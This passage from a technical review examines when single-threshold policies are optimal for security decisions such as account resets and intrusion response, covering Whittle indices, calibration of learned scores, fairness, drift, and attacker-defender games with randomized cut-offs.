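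The problem becomes much harder when one analyst has to divide their time among many accounts. Theorists call this a restless bandit problem, because each account keeps changing even when nobody attends to it. In general, the exact solution is intractable for large numbers of accounts. Peter Whittle proposed a simpler approach that considers each account separately and adds a hypothetical subsidy for each step in which the account is left alone. The *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy that makes leaving the account alone at least as good as acting. If there is time for three accounts, the analyst takes the three with the highest indices.

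Based on immediate costs, an account with trust score x has an index of 5 − 8x. Accounts with trust scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50 therefore have indices of 3.4, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.0. An analyst with time for three would skip the last, even though its score is below the idle cut-off of 0.625. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) defines the index in terms of cut-offs for a problem of choosing among radio channels. Each subsidy has its own cut-off on the belief, and the index of a belief is the lowest subsidy at which acting is no longer worthwhile.

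This works only if raising the subsidy never makes acting worthwhile where it was not before. This property, called indexability, can be hard to prove. Meshram and colleagues cite two earlier results, one requiring a discount factor below 1/3 for two states and the other requiring one below 1/2 for more states. The account example has a discount factor of 0.86, so it meets neither requirement. Their own conditions allow discount factors close to 1, and in their simulations the index policy did better than both a short-sighted policy and taking turns.

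*Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks* (Liu and Zhao, 2011) applies the index to a security problem. In each step, a team can check K of a network's N components, and it repairs any of those that attackers have compromised. The team can't observe a component between checks, so the component's last observed state and the time since then contain all the relevant information. Liu and Zhao prove that the problem is indexable and find a formula for the index.

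If the components are identical, the index policy is optimal over any finite number of steps. The team checks the components that have gone longest without a check or repair, since these are the most likely to be compromised, and it doesn't need to know how likely attacks are. No fixed cut-off describes this rule, because the probability of compromise at which the team checks a component depends on how many components there are. With one check per step and a takeover probability of 0.05, the team checks each server when its probability of compromise reaches about 0.2 if there are 5 servers, and about 0.6 if there are 20.

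When components differ, the one most likely to be compromised does not always take priority. Suppose two servers were clean at their last check and would cause equal losses if compromised. An attacker takes over the first with probability 0.5 per step and the second with probability 0.05. The team checked the first one step ago and the second five steps ago. Their probabilities of compromise are now 0.50 and 0.23, but Liu and Zhao's equations give them indices of 0.40 and 0.63. The second server takes priority because it will probably stay clean for longer after a check, while the first will soon need another one.

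When a system has a limited number of components that differ, the index is usually only an approximation. *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, such priority rules approach the optimum as the system grows. An index can also handle accounts that are best reset when trust is high. *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2021) extends a fast method for calculating the index to these reverse threshold policies.

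### Deadlines and changing conditions

The best cut-off can also change over time. In the account example, it was 0.625 with one decision left, 0.764 with two and about 0.772 with three or more. If the account will close on a known date, the administrator should tolerate more suspicion at the end, because a reset then has less time to be useful.

Using a cut-off of 0.772 at every step would cause little harm. In the last step, it leads to an unnecessary reset only for scores between 0.625 and 0.772, and the resulting loss is at most 1.18. One step earlier, the largest possible loss is 0.12.

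A compulsory reset in the next step has a similar effect, as it does for servers. It lowers the cut-off on trust from 0.772 to 0.736, which raises the cut-off on the intrusion probability from 0.228 to 0.264. This agrees with *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, where the cut-off on the intrusion probability never falls as the next compulsory recovery approaches.

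Conditions may also change without a deadline, for example if attackers are more active at weekends. If the takeover probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15 with two decisions left, keeping the cut-off at 0.764 instead of raising it to 0.813 adds at most 0.67 to the loss per decision. With the detector in the example, it usually adds nothing, because scores between 0.764 and 0.813 do not occur after the first reset.

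If the administrator knows the current conditions and how they will change, a table with one cut-off for each condition or date is enough. If the conditions are hidden, the belief must cover them too. For example, an administrator who doesn't know whether a new attack tool is in circulation must estimate the probability that it is, as well as the trust score. The problem then resembles the one with two kinds of attacker, and a single number may not be enough.

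If each decision under the simple rule loses at most d, assuming the best decisions afterwards, the total discounted loss from using the wrong cut-off is at most d / (1 − 0.86), or about 7.1d. This bound can be very loose. In the endless account problem, a fixed cut-off of 0.625 can lose 2.25 in one decision, so the bound is about 16. The actual loss starting just after a reset is only 1.3, because the scores that cause large losses do not occur at every step. Simulating the simple rule gives a much better estimate.

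### Signals that depend on earlier decisions

So far, we have assumed that the detector works the same way at every trust score. This assumption fails if a central team sees only the verdicts of local analysts who already know the current score, because each verdict then depends on both the evidence and what everyone believed beforehand. Economists call this *social learning*.

Suppose the central team can reset an account now or wait for one verdict from the analyst and decide in the next step. Resetting a compromised account is worth 5 now and 4 one step later, and resetting a legitimate one always loses 3. The analyst sees an alert with probability 0.9 if the account is compromised and 0.1 if it is legitimate. The analyst reports the account as suspicious only if its trust score, updated with this signal, is below 0.1.

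If the score starts above 0.5, even an alert leaves it above 0.1. The verdict will be "not suspicious" whatever the analyst sees, so waiting for it brings no information. Just below 0.5, the verdict depends on the signal and reveals it completely. The central team's best decisions are therefore:

| Trust score | Best decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Reset | Compromise is so likely that waiting costs too much |
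| 0.34 to 0.50 | Wait | The verdict will reveal whether there was an alert |
| 0.50 to 0.625 | Reset | The verdict will reveal nothing |
| Above 0.625 | Wait | The account is probably legitimate |

An account with a score of 0.55 gets a reset, while a less trusted account with a score of 0.45 does not. At 0.45, the expected value is 1.85 for waiting and 1.40 for an immediate reset. At 0.55, it is 0.15 for waiting and 0.60 for an immediate reset.

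The usual concavity argument fails here because it requires the expected cost of any plan to be linear in the trust score. That holds only if each signal's probability in each state is the same at every score. In this example, those probabilities jump at a score of 0.5, so the lowest cost can jump too.

Krishnamurthy found that the best policy can have several cut-offs when the task is to detect a change from the decisions of a series of agents. Each agent sees a private observation, makes the choice that minimises its own immediate loss, and passes on only that choice. In one numerical example, where the change comes after 20 steps on average and each observation is right nine times in ten, the best policy has three cut-offs, so it can declare a change at one probability but wait at a higher one. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) contrasts this with ordinary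 change detection, which needs only one cut-off.

For a model of this kind, *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* proves that the beliefs at which stopping is best form at most three separate intervals, so a learner could search for the ends of those intervals. Krishnamurthy also gives conditions under which a single cut-off is still optimal when decisions are shared instead of observations.

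In the example with the analyst, using a single cut-off of 0.34 anyway lowers the expected value by at most 0.5 per decision. But the central team could do better by asking for the alert instead of the verdict. Waiting would then be informative at every score, and the single cut-off would be optimal. At a score of 0.55, seeing the alert would raise the expected value from 0.60 to 1.46. Krishnamurthy proves more generally that detecting a change from agents' decisions never gives a lower expected loss than detecting it from their observations.

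The same difficulty can arise with automated monitoring. Krishnamurthy studies sensors that choose between two modes according to the current belief and obtains similar results. A security system that turns on detailed logging only when trust drops below a certain level has such a sensor. Waiting yields poor evidence just above that level and much better evidence just below it, so a reset could be the best choice just above the level even if waiting is better just below it.

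## What changes when the trust score itself is learned?

The theorems so far concern a trust score that Bayes' rule computes from known probabilities. Deployed systems more often apply a cut-off to the output of a classifier, a program that has learned from past examples to tell suspicious behaviour from normal. That output may lie between 0 and 1 without being a probability. A single cut-off on it can still be the best rule, but this no longer follows from a theorem about beliefs, so someone has to check it against data.

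### What a single decision needs

Let p be the share of compromised accounts among those with a given trust score. With the figures from the account example, a reset has an average value of 8p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.375. A single cut-off is best if this value satisfies the single-crossing condition, meaning that it changes sign at most once, from positive to negative, as the trust score rises.

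The condition does not require the scores to be calibrated. Suppose a classifier sorts accounts into four equally large bands with trust scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.995. In these bands, 60, 45, 10 and 1 per cent of the accounts, respectively, are compromised. The scores are far too optimistic, and the usual cut-off of 0.625 would reset no accounts. But a cut-off of 0.90 resets the two lowest bands and achieves the maximum possible gain, which is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 for one account from each band.

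Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that moving the cut-off removes the entire loss from miscalibration if the observed frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. However, moving the cut-off requires the same data on outcomes as recalibrating the score.

A wrong order can be harmless, depending on the costs. If the two highest bands swapped places, so that the shares were 60, 45, 1 and 10 per cent, a reset would still pay only in the first two. But if a needless reset wasted only 0.2, a reset would pay whenever more than 3.8 per cent of accounts were compromised, so the administrator should reset the top band and spare the one below it. A single crossing is guaranteed at any costs only if the compromised share never rises with trust. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) makes a similar assumption about scores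 in general, stating that a threshold policy is optimal when a higher score implies a higher probability of the outcome.

### Four bands in the wrong order

Now suppose the shares, from lowest to highest trust, are 60, 10, 45 and 1 per cent. In each row, the last column gives the total for one account from each band if the administrator resets that row's band and every band below it.

| Band | Compromised share | Value of a reset | Total with the cut-off just above this band |
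|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest trust | 60% | +1.80 | 1.80 |
| Second | 10% | −2.20 | −0.40 |
| Third | 45% | +0.60 | 0.20 |
| Highest trust | 1% | −2.92 | −2.72 |

The best single cut-off resets only the lowest band and gains 1.8. Resetting the lowest and third bands gains 2.4, so the single cut-off misses a quarter of the possible gain. Moving it can't help, because any cut-off that resets the third band also resets the second, which loses 2.2 to gain 0.6.

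Rescaling the score without changing the order does not help either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers, proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves the top-ranked option unchanged. Such a correction can fix the level of a score but not a bad ranking. A common method of this kind, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, merges neighbouring bands that are in the wrong order. Here it would merge the second and third bands into one with a share of 27.5 per cent. That is below 37.5 per cent, so the gain stays at 1.8.

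A correction that can change the order of the bands works. The administrator can replace each band's score with the observed share of compromised accounts in that band, then again use a single cut-off. Resetting every account whose new score is above 0.375 gains 2.4. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that no rule using only the original score can do better.

Before adopting such a correction, I would want to know why the third band is so bad. Perhaps attackers in that band use stolen company laptops, and the classifier treats a company laptop as strong evidence that the user is legitimate. Retraining the classifier with better information would then be better than a rule that resets a more trusted account but not a less trusted one.

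### Accounts that share a score

Groups of accounts within a band can differ greatly from the band's average. Suppose half the accounts in the third band belong to automated programs and half to employees, and that 80 per cent of the program accounts and 10 per cent of the employee accounts are compromised. Resetting only the program accounts gains 1.7 per account, averaged over the whole band, compared with 0.6 for resetting every account.

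Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss. They derive a lower limit on the resulting cost using only the mean and variance of those probabilities. In this example the limit is 0.65 per account, and the actual cost is 1.1. No cut-off on the score can recover that cost. Recalibration cannot recover it either, because the 45 per cent is already correct as an average.

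Differences between groups of users are a special case. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study pretrial detention and prove that, without fairness constraints, the best rule detains every defendant whose risk exceeds one uniform threshold. Risk here means the probability given everything known about the person, including group membership, and a learned score may differ from that probability.

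Suppose that, at a trust score of 0.6, 20 per cent of office workers' accounts and 50 per cent of contractors' accounts are compromised. If the groups are equally large, the average is 35 per cent, which is below the administrator's standard of 37.5 per cent, so the administrator resets neither group's accounts, even though resetting a contractor's account would gain 1. To apply the same standard to everyone, the administrator needs either a different cut-off on the raw score for each group or a score that corresponds to the same probability of compromise in both. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues that a miscalibrated score amounts to an inappropriate decision threshold.

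Calibration within each group is still a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If different groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy people who live in risky areas. A security system that scored accounts mainly by the country of their network address could refuse careful users abroad in the same way.

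They also warn that the outcomes used for training can be biased. Police may record the same offence more often in one group than in another, so a model that predicts arrests overstates that group's risk. Similarly, if security analysts investigate contractors more closely, they will confirm more compromises among contractors, and a classifier trained on confirmed cases will give contractors lower trust scores.

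A single threshold on true risk can also be wrong when a compromise does more harm on some accounts than on others. If resetting a compromised administrator's account saves 27 instead of 5, because it protects many other accounts, a reset is worthwhile when the risk of compromise is above 10 per cent. An organisation might also require that legitimate users in every group face the same rate of needless resets. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the best rule under this constraint generally uses a separate threshold for each group, even when the risk estimates are perfect.

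### Repeated decisions need a score with a memory

A score can be calibrated, satisfy the single-crossing condition and still leave out part of the history. Suppose a weaker detector fires with probability 0.6 on a compromised account and 0.2 on a legitimate one. Each account starts with trust 0.90, and the administrator does nothing for two steps. A perfectly calibrated classifier that uses only the latest signal assigns trust 0.67 to every account with an alert in the second step. If only one decision remains, the cut-off is 0.625, so the administrator resets none of these accounts.

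The correct trust score is 0.47 for those of these accounts that also had an alert in the first step, and 0.75 for the others. Resetting the accounts with two alerts would gain about 1.3 each, and they make up about 8 in every 100 accounts.

In the theorems, a learned score can replace the belief only if it is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the current score and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict future costs or scores.

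A trust score can give the correct present probability and still not be enough for a single cut-off. With two decisions left, the cut-off in the account example was 0.764 when the takeover probability was 0.05 and 0.813 when it was 0.15. Two accounts may both have a correct trust score of 0.79, but if one has the higher takeover probability because its owner's password is in a leaked database, only that account needs a reset. The score must also account for past resets. A classifier that averages behaviour over the past month may keep the score low after a successful reset, so the administrator would reset the same account repeatedly.

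Some systems carry the history forward without Bayes' rule. In *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026), the device combines the previous trust score with the similarity of the face now in view, using weights that depend on the time since the last update. If the camera detects no face, trust decays, and the device locks when trust falls below a fixed threshold. Elapsed time determines how quickly old evidence fades, whereas Bayes' rule would also account for how reliable each observation is.

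### Drift and wrong alert models

A score that works today may fail next year, for example because attacks become rarer. With the bands in the right order, the shares of compromised accounts are 60, 45, 10 and 1 per cent. If the odds of compromise in every band fall to a quarter of their previous level, the shares in the two lowest bands become 27 and 17 per cent. Resetting one account from each of those two bands then loses about 2.5 in total, where it used to gain 2.4. The order of the bands has not changed, so a new cut-off is enough, and in this case it should be low enough to reset nobody.

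Other changes alter the order in which the score ranks accounts. If employees start connecting through a service that routes their traffic abroad, a foreign address is no longer evidence of theft. Many legitimate accounts then drop into the lowest band, and the classifier needs retraining.

Filtering cases before the decision can have a similar effect. Somani and Joshi (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found that a ranking model's scores could be calibrated when the model produced them but miscalibrated by the time the system used them, because filters had removed some of the candidates in between. Recalibrating at the point of use cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by 60 to 80 per cent in a live test in two regions. A firewall that blocks obvious attacks before the system uses a classifier's score would change the meaning of that score in the same way.

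Using Bayes' rule does not avoid these problems, because the alert probabilities it uses may be out of date. Suppose a software update raises the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3, but the administrator still assumes 0.1. In the opening example, an alert then lowers the calculated trust score from 0.875 to 0.44, when it should be 0.70. After one signal, the scores are still in the right order, since an alert still lowers trust and silence still raises it.

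After several signals, the outdated model can also rank accounts in the wrong order. Consider an account whose state never changes, with three alerts and two quiet steps. The outdated model multiplies the odds of compromise by 9 for each alert and divides them by 9 for each quiet step, so the odds end up 9 times higher. The correct factors are 3 for an alert and 1/7 for a quiet step, which multiply the odds by 27/49, or about 0.55. The model therefore ranks the account as much more suspicious than a similar one with no signals yet, although it is safer, and no choice of cut-off can correct that ranking.

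*Belief-State Engine* says that with a learned model, its guarantees are only as strong as the model is accurate, and that none of them hold if the model is wrong outright. It suggests treating uncertain probabilities as further hidden variables, which makes the belief larger and usually harder to update. Hammar calls the assumption of a perfect model unrealistic and drops it in the fifth paper of his thesis. One way to handle an imperfect model is to adapt the cut-off to each new scenario, as Ge and colleagues do.

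Another approach is minimax change detection, which chooses the rule that does best in the worst case the defender considers plausible. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.1, but a compromised account may set off alerts with any probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Under a rule designed for 0.9, an alert and a quiet step cancel each other out, so evidence doesn't build up steadily against an attacker who sets off alerts half the time.

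A rule designed for 0.5 multiplies the odds by 5 after an alert and by 5/9 after a quiet step. It makes steady progress towards detecting both attackers, but when false alarms must be very rare, it takes roughly a quarter longer than the specialised rule to detect the noisier one. The quieter attacker is the least favourable case, meaning the hardest to distinguish from normal activity. The robust rule still uses a single cut-off, but applies it to a more cautiously computed statistic.

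Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, extend this idea to a defender who can use only one of several monitoring methods at a time. Their algorithm minimises the worst-case average delay as false alarms become very rare, while limiting how often the defender uses each method before a change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (2024) lists estimating the unknown behaviour from the incoming data as an alternative. Neither covers the software update above, which changed the alerts from legitimate accounts. *Quickest Detection with Rough Path Signatures* (2026) formulates the harder problem where the behaviour before the change is also uncertain.

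### How recent systems validated their scores

*ZT-DAC* (Chandrasekaran, Popoola and colleagues, 2026) proposes access control for solar panels, batteries and similar equipment on the power grid. Written rules check each request and compute a trust score from 0 to 100. A machine learning model then predicts a second score, and the system allows the request only if both scores are at least 85.

The researchers trained the model to reproduce the scores a fixed formula gave to synthetic requests, without showing it the formula. Its predictions were off by 2.07 points on average. This is evidence that the model can imitate the formula, but if the formula ranks requests badly, so will the model. None of their measures compares the score with how often compromise actually occurred.

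Their model wrongly denied 3.9 per cent of legitimate requests and allowed 10.7 per cent of illegitimate ones. The paper describes these as requests from the testing set, but the reported counts add up to 5,248, the size of the whole dataset. If the counts do cover the whole dataset, they include the 70 per cent used for training, so the error rates on new requests could be higher.

In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) compute a risk score for sessions on Amazon's cloud service. The score is a weighted sum of eight features, such as the reputation of the network address and the rate of requests, plus a small contribution from an anomaly detector. A session scoring below 50 continues normally, one scoring from 50 up to 80 needs a second proof of identity, and one scoring 80 or above loses access.

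All 8,500 records in their test were synthetic, and they assigned the risk labels by score range. A score will agree with labels derived from it, so the reported precision of 94.4 per cent is weak evidence about real attacks. They call the results indicative, not a validation on live data.

They chose the cut-offs to maximise the F1 score while aiming to keep false positives below 10 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged sessions that are attacks with the share of attacks that the system flags. It ignores how much harm a missed attack or a needless interruption does. Other fields also often set thresholds without weighing such harms. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that medicine has had a formula since 1975 for the best threshold given probabilities and patients' utilities, but that medical practice has generally not relied on it.

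*Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.041, the average gap between the system's stated confidence in its answers and its observed accuracy. But the paper recommends thresholding a separate risk score, and for that score it reports only how well it separates the two classes. That is useful evidence about ranking, but it doesn't establish that a risk of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of attack.

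An evaluation also has to report both wrongly granted and wrongly refused access. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, compared mined rules with a learned model on public access policies. For one policy, the result reversed depending on which error was measured, under four of the five ways of selecting the rules. They also tested absolute vetoes that people or language models had written from the policy text. Even among vetoes that transcribed an explicit restriction, 50 to 70 per cent blocked at least one request that the full policy allowed, so a faulty veto can cause wrong refusals even when the score is sound.

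### Tests on logged decisions

An operator can first sort past accounts into score bands and estimate the share of compromised accounts in each, with a margin of error. The operator can then use the organisation's own costs to check whether the value of a reset changes sign more than once across the bands.

The ROC curve gives a related test that doesn't depend on costs. For every possible cut-off, it plots the share of compromised accounts that the rule would reset against the share of legitimate ones. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that this curve is concave exactly when the probability of the event never falls as the score for it rises. In the four-band example, the curve is steep for the lowest band, nearly flat for the second and steep again for the third, so it is not concave. A common summary of the curve, the area under it, is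 0.72 here, but it doesn't show which bands break the concavity.

Gneiting and Vogel point out that curves from real samples are typically not concave, so a small dent may be due to chance. A fairer test is to choose the bands to reset on one half of the log, then compare their gain with the best cut-off's gain on the other half. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a single measure that bounds how much a correction could gain over thresholding the raw score, provided the correction changes direction only a limited number of times.

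The ROC curve also helps diagnose drift, because it stays the same when only the overall rate of attacks changes. If the compromised shares have changed but the curve has not, a new cut-off is probably enough. If the curve has changed shape, the score itself needs to be re-examined.

Next, the operator can split each band by user group, number of earlier alerts and time since the last reset. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration by the difference in outcomes between groups at the same score. The same comparison works for accounts with different histories. If accounts with the same score have outcome rates of 20 and 50 per cent depending on their earlier alerts, the score has lost information needed for the decision.

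All these tests need outcomes, and logs contain them only for some accounts. A reset may wipe the evidence of an intrusion, and nobody may ever investigate an account that the administrator left alone. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. Performance on the observed cases can therefore be misleading. For the remaining cases, the study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, which are informative but imperfect. Security analysts could review preserved logs of reset accounts in the same way.

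Without further assumptions, missing outcomes mean that we can only estimate the share of compromised accounts as a range. Suppose a band contains 100 accounts, and analysts have investigated 40 and found 10 compromised. The share in the whole band could be anything from 10 to 70 per cent. A reset is worthwhile only above 37.5 per cent, so we can't tell from the log whether to reset these accounts. If analysts investigate another 40 and find 4 compromised, the range narrows to 14 to 34 per cent, which is entirely below the threshold, so the accounts should not be reset.

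*Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges of this kind for the risk of extreme losses, and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. For a cut-off, the most useful checks are in bands whose range includes the break-even share. Choosing accounts at random within a band, regardless of the action the system took, reduces the number of checks needed. About 20 checks would usually be enough to show that a band with a 10 per cent share is below 37.5 per cent, but showing that a band with a 45 per cent share is above that level would take about 170.

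## What happens when the attacker knows the cut-off?

The best cut-off depends on how attackers behave, and attackers may change their behaviour once they know the cut-off. A rule that is optimal against a fixed attacker can therefore do badly against one who adapts.

In the account example, the best policy soon amounts to resetting after every alert, because a compromised account sets off an alert with probability 0.9 in each step. On average, the attacker gets only 0.11 unnoticed steps before an alert or the loss of the account, and does damage of 1.6. A slower attack might do damage of 8 instead of 15 per unnoticed step, but set off an alert with probability only 0.2 in each step. The attacker would then get 2.2 unnoticed steps on average and do total damage of 17.8, eleven times as much as before.

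The trust score is wrong too, because it still relies on the old alert probability. The administrator could recompute the score and the cut-off for the slower attacker, but the attacker could then change again. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

### A game about timing

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) turn their intrusion problem into a game of this kind. The defender now has seven actions, again in a fixed order from revoking certificates to blocking the gateway, and decides when to take the next one. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to give it up. The game ends when the attacker gives up, when the defender blocks the gateway, or when an earlier action by the defender stops the intrusion.

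The defender sees only alerts, while the attacker also sees the defender's past actions and the true state, so he can calculate the probability the defender assigns to an intrusion. Few real attackers know this much, which makes the model conservative in that respect.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The defender gains by acting during an intrusion, and loses by acting when there is none or by letting one continue. If the attacker gives up, both sides get zero for that step.

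If the attacker's strategy is fixed and does not depend on the defender's belief, the single-defender theorem still applies, so the defender has a best response with one cut-off for each action.

The paper's theorem is too broad because it extends this claim to every attacker strategy in the model, including those that depend on the belief. Suppose the defender has one action left, which earns 1 during an intrusion and loses 1 otherwise, and the defender loses 10 for each step of an undisturbed intrusion. Suppose also that the attacker gives up as soon as the intrusion probability reaches 0.5.

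- At an intrusion probability of 0.45, the attacker will carry on. Acting has an expected value of −0.10. Waiting loses 4.5 now and can earn at most 1 later, so the defender should act.
- At 0.55, any intrusion will end in this step anyway. Acting earns nothing and costs 0.45 on average. Waiting costs nothing now, and a needless action later costs no more than one today, so the defender should wait.

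The defender therefore acts when the evidence is weaker and waits when it is stronger. As with the local analysts' verdicts, this happens because the probabilities change with the belief.

The attacker's best response also uses cut-offs. In the 2023 paper, the attacker starts an intrusion only if the defender's probability of acting is below one value, and gives up an intrusion once that probability reaches a second value. This result assumes that the defender never becomes less likely to act as suspicion rises and always acts when certain of an intrusion.

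In his thesis, Hammar places the attacker's cut-offs on the intrusion probability itself, which makes the attacker's rule more flexible. A defender with one strict cut-off acts with probability 0 or 1, so the earlier rule, based on that probability, can't distinguish an attacker just below the cut-off from one far below it. The attacker just below it may want to leave before the next alert. With seven defensive actions, the attacker has 14 cut-offs, two for each number of actions the defender has left.

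### Learning by playing against past opponents

Computing an exact equilibrium of such a game is generally intractable. Hammar and Stadler approximate one with fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly learns a reply to the opponent's past behaviour. Their version, threshold fictitious play (T-FP), searches only for cut-offs:

1. Both sides start with random cut-offs.
2. The defender uses the SPSA method described earlier to search for the seven cut-offs that do best against the attacker's current strategy.
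3. The defender adds these cut-offs to a list. The new strategy is a random choice from the whole list.
4. The attacker does the same with his 14 cut-offs.
5. Both sides repeat the process until neither could gain much by switching.

The result is a randomised strategy. If the defender's list for one action contained the cut-offs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the probability of an intrusion were 0.6, the defender would take that action with probability 2/3.

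The measure in the last step is called exploitability. It adds up what each side could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero at an equilibrium. The algorithm can only estimate it, because it has to find those best responses by learning. If it learns a response that is less than the best, the estimate is too low.

Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games when each reply is a best response. T-FP doesn't guarantee that, because SPSA may stop at a local optimum and the best reply may not be a set of cut-offs. The first version of the work, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), therefore says only that the exploitability results suggest convergence.

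### What the experiment found

Hammar and Stadler used the same emulated company network as before. They estimated the alert probabilities from about eight days of measurements (23,000 steps) and then ran 500 rounds of fictitious play with each of four random seeds. One run took about five hours of simulation. After every round, they evaluated both strategies on 500 simulated episodes and 5 emulated ones.

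Exploitability fell to small values, and the learning curves levelled off after about 100 rounds. As the attacker adapted, the defender trained with T-FP improved, while two fixed rules did worse and worse. One rule acted on every alert, and the other acted once the Snort detection system had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the T-FP defender and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the rule that acted on every alert, but only because it tended to use up all seven actions, including blocking the gateway, before an attack began.

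The learned defender also blocked the largest share of the attacker's traffic, and only slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule. T-FP converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that does not assume cut-offs. A third algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, reduced its own approximation error to below 5 within an hour. Hammar and Stadler think it is difficult to compare T-FP with that algorithm more closely because the two work so differently.

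The dynamic programming results also show that the attacker does best when the intrusion probability is about 0.25. Hammar and Stadler argue that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but that a much more suspicious defender would use up the defensive actions before the attack could begin.

This is good evidence that fixed alert rules get worse against an attacker who learns, but it doesn't count against a fixed cut-off on the belief, because neither fixed rule used one. The experiment also can't confirm the theorem about cut-offs. Hammar and Stadler point out that the learned defender becomes more likely to act as the intrusion probability rises, as the theorem predicts, but any random mixture of cut-offs has this property.

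The attacker was limited too. He chose when to start and stop an intrusion, but the emulation drew his commands at random from a fixed list. An attacker who could also choose how much attention to attract, like the one in the account example, might find weaknesses that this one could not.

### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

Three claims about cut-offs are easy to confuse. The first is that some best response to a given attacker is a threshold policy. The second is that the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use cut-offs. The third is that a defender who must announce a policy in advance can do no better than to announce one fixed cut-off.

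In a small example, an administrator chooses a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.5 and resets accounts with a trust score below it. An attacker can stay away or work quietly enough to keep the score between those two values, since both cut-offs would catch anything louder. The administrator loses 4 to needless resets with the stricter cut-off or 1 with the looser one, and another 10 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 5 if he succeeds and loses 5 if the administrator resets the account.

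| Cut-off | The attacker stays away | The attacker works quietly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | administrator loses 4, attacker gains 0 | administrator loses 4, attacker loses 5 |
| 0.5 | administrator loses 1, attacker gains 0 | administrator loses 11, attacker gains 5 |

The first claim holds here. If the attacker stays away, the best reply is 0.5, and if he attacks, it is 0.8.

The second claim is false if each side must make one definite choice. If the administrator sets the cut-off at 0.5, the attacker attacks, which makes 0.8 the better choice. At 0.8 the attacker stays away, which makes 0.5 better again. If both sides randomise, there is an equilibrium in which the administrator uses each cut-off half the time and the attacker attacks with probability 0.3. The administrator's expected loss is 4.

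The third claim is also false. The better of the two fixed announcements is 0.8, with which the administrator also loses 4. But suppose the administrator announces that each account will face the stricter cut-off with probability 0.6, and the attacker can't tell which one applies. An attack has an expected gain of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so he doesn't attack. The administrator then loses only 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.

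The saving comes from announcing the probabilities and keeping to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other side then chooses its best reply. Randomising alone does not produce the saving, since the equilibrium is also random and loses 4.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also the best one to announce, so the distinction doesn't matter in Hammar and Stadler's model. Their theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, possibly with randomisation, and that one exists without randomisation if the defender always knows whether an intrusion is under way. It doesn't establish that the equilibrium consists of cut-offs. That would require the best reply to every random mixture of cut-offs to be a cut-off, and the attacker who gives up at 0.5 is a counterexample.

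### How much a random cut-off can save

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies the announcement problem with a range of cut-offs. In its running example, an attacker guesses passwords and chooses how many to try per second, while the defender chooses the rate of login attempts that triggers an inspection. The usual method picks the cut-off with the lowest expected cost for a given mix of attacks and normal use. An attacker who knows that cut-off can stay just below it.

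In one mathematical example, the cut-off t runs from 0, where the defender inspects everything, to 1, where the defender inspects nothing. Some attackers ignore the cut-off. If they were the only attackers, the best cut-off would be 0.5, and the defender's loss would be 0.5. Strategic attackers gain 1 + t from an unnoticed attack of strength t and lose 1 if the defender catches them. Their attacks are so harmful that the defender wants to deter them completely.

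The only fixed cut-off that does this is 0, with a loss of 1. The best random strategy uses 0 half the time and 0.5 with probability 0.4, and spreads the remaining 0.1 probability over the cut-offs in between. Its expected loss is about 0.78.

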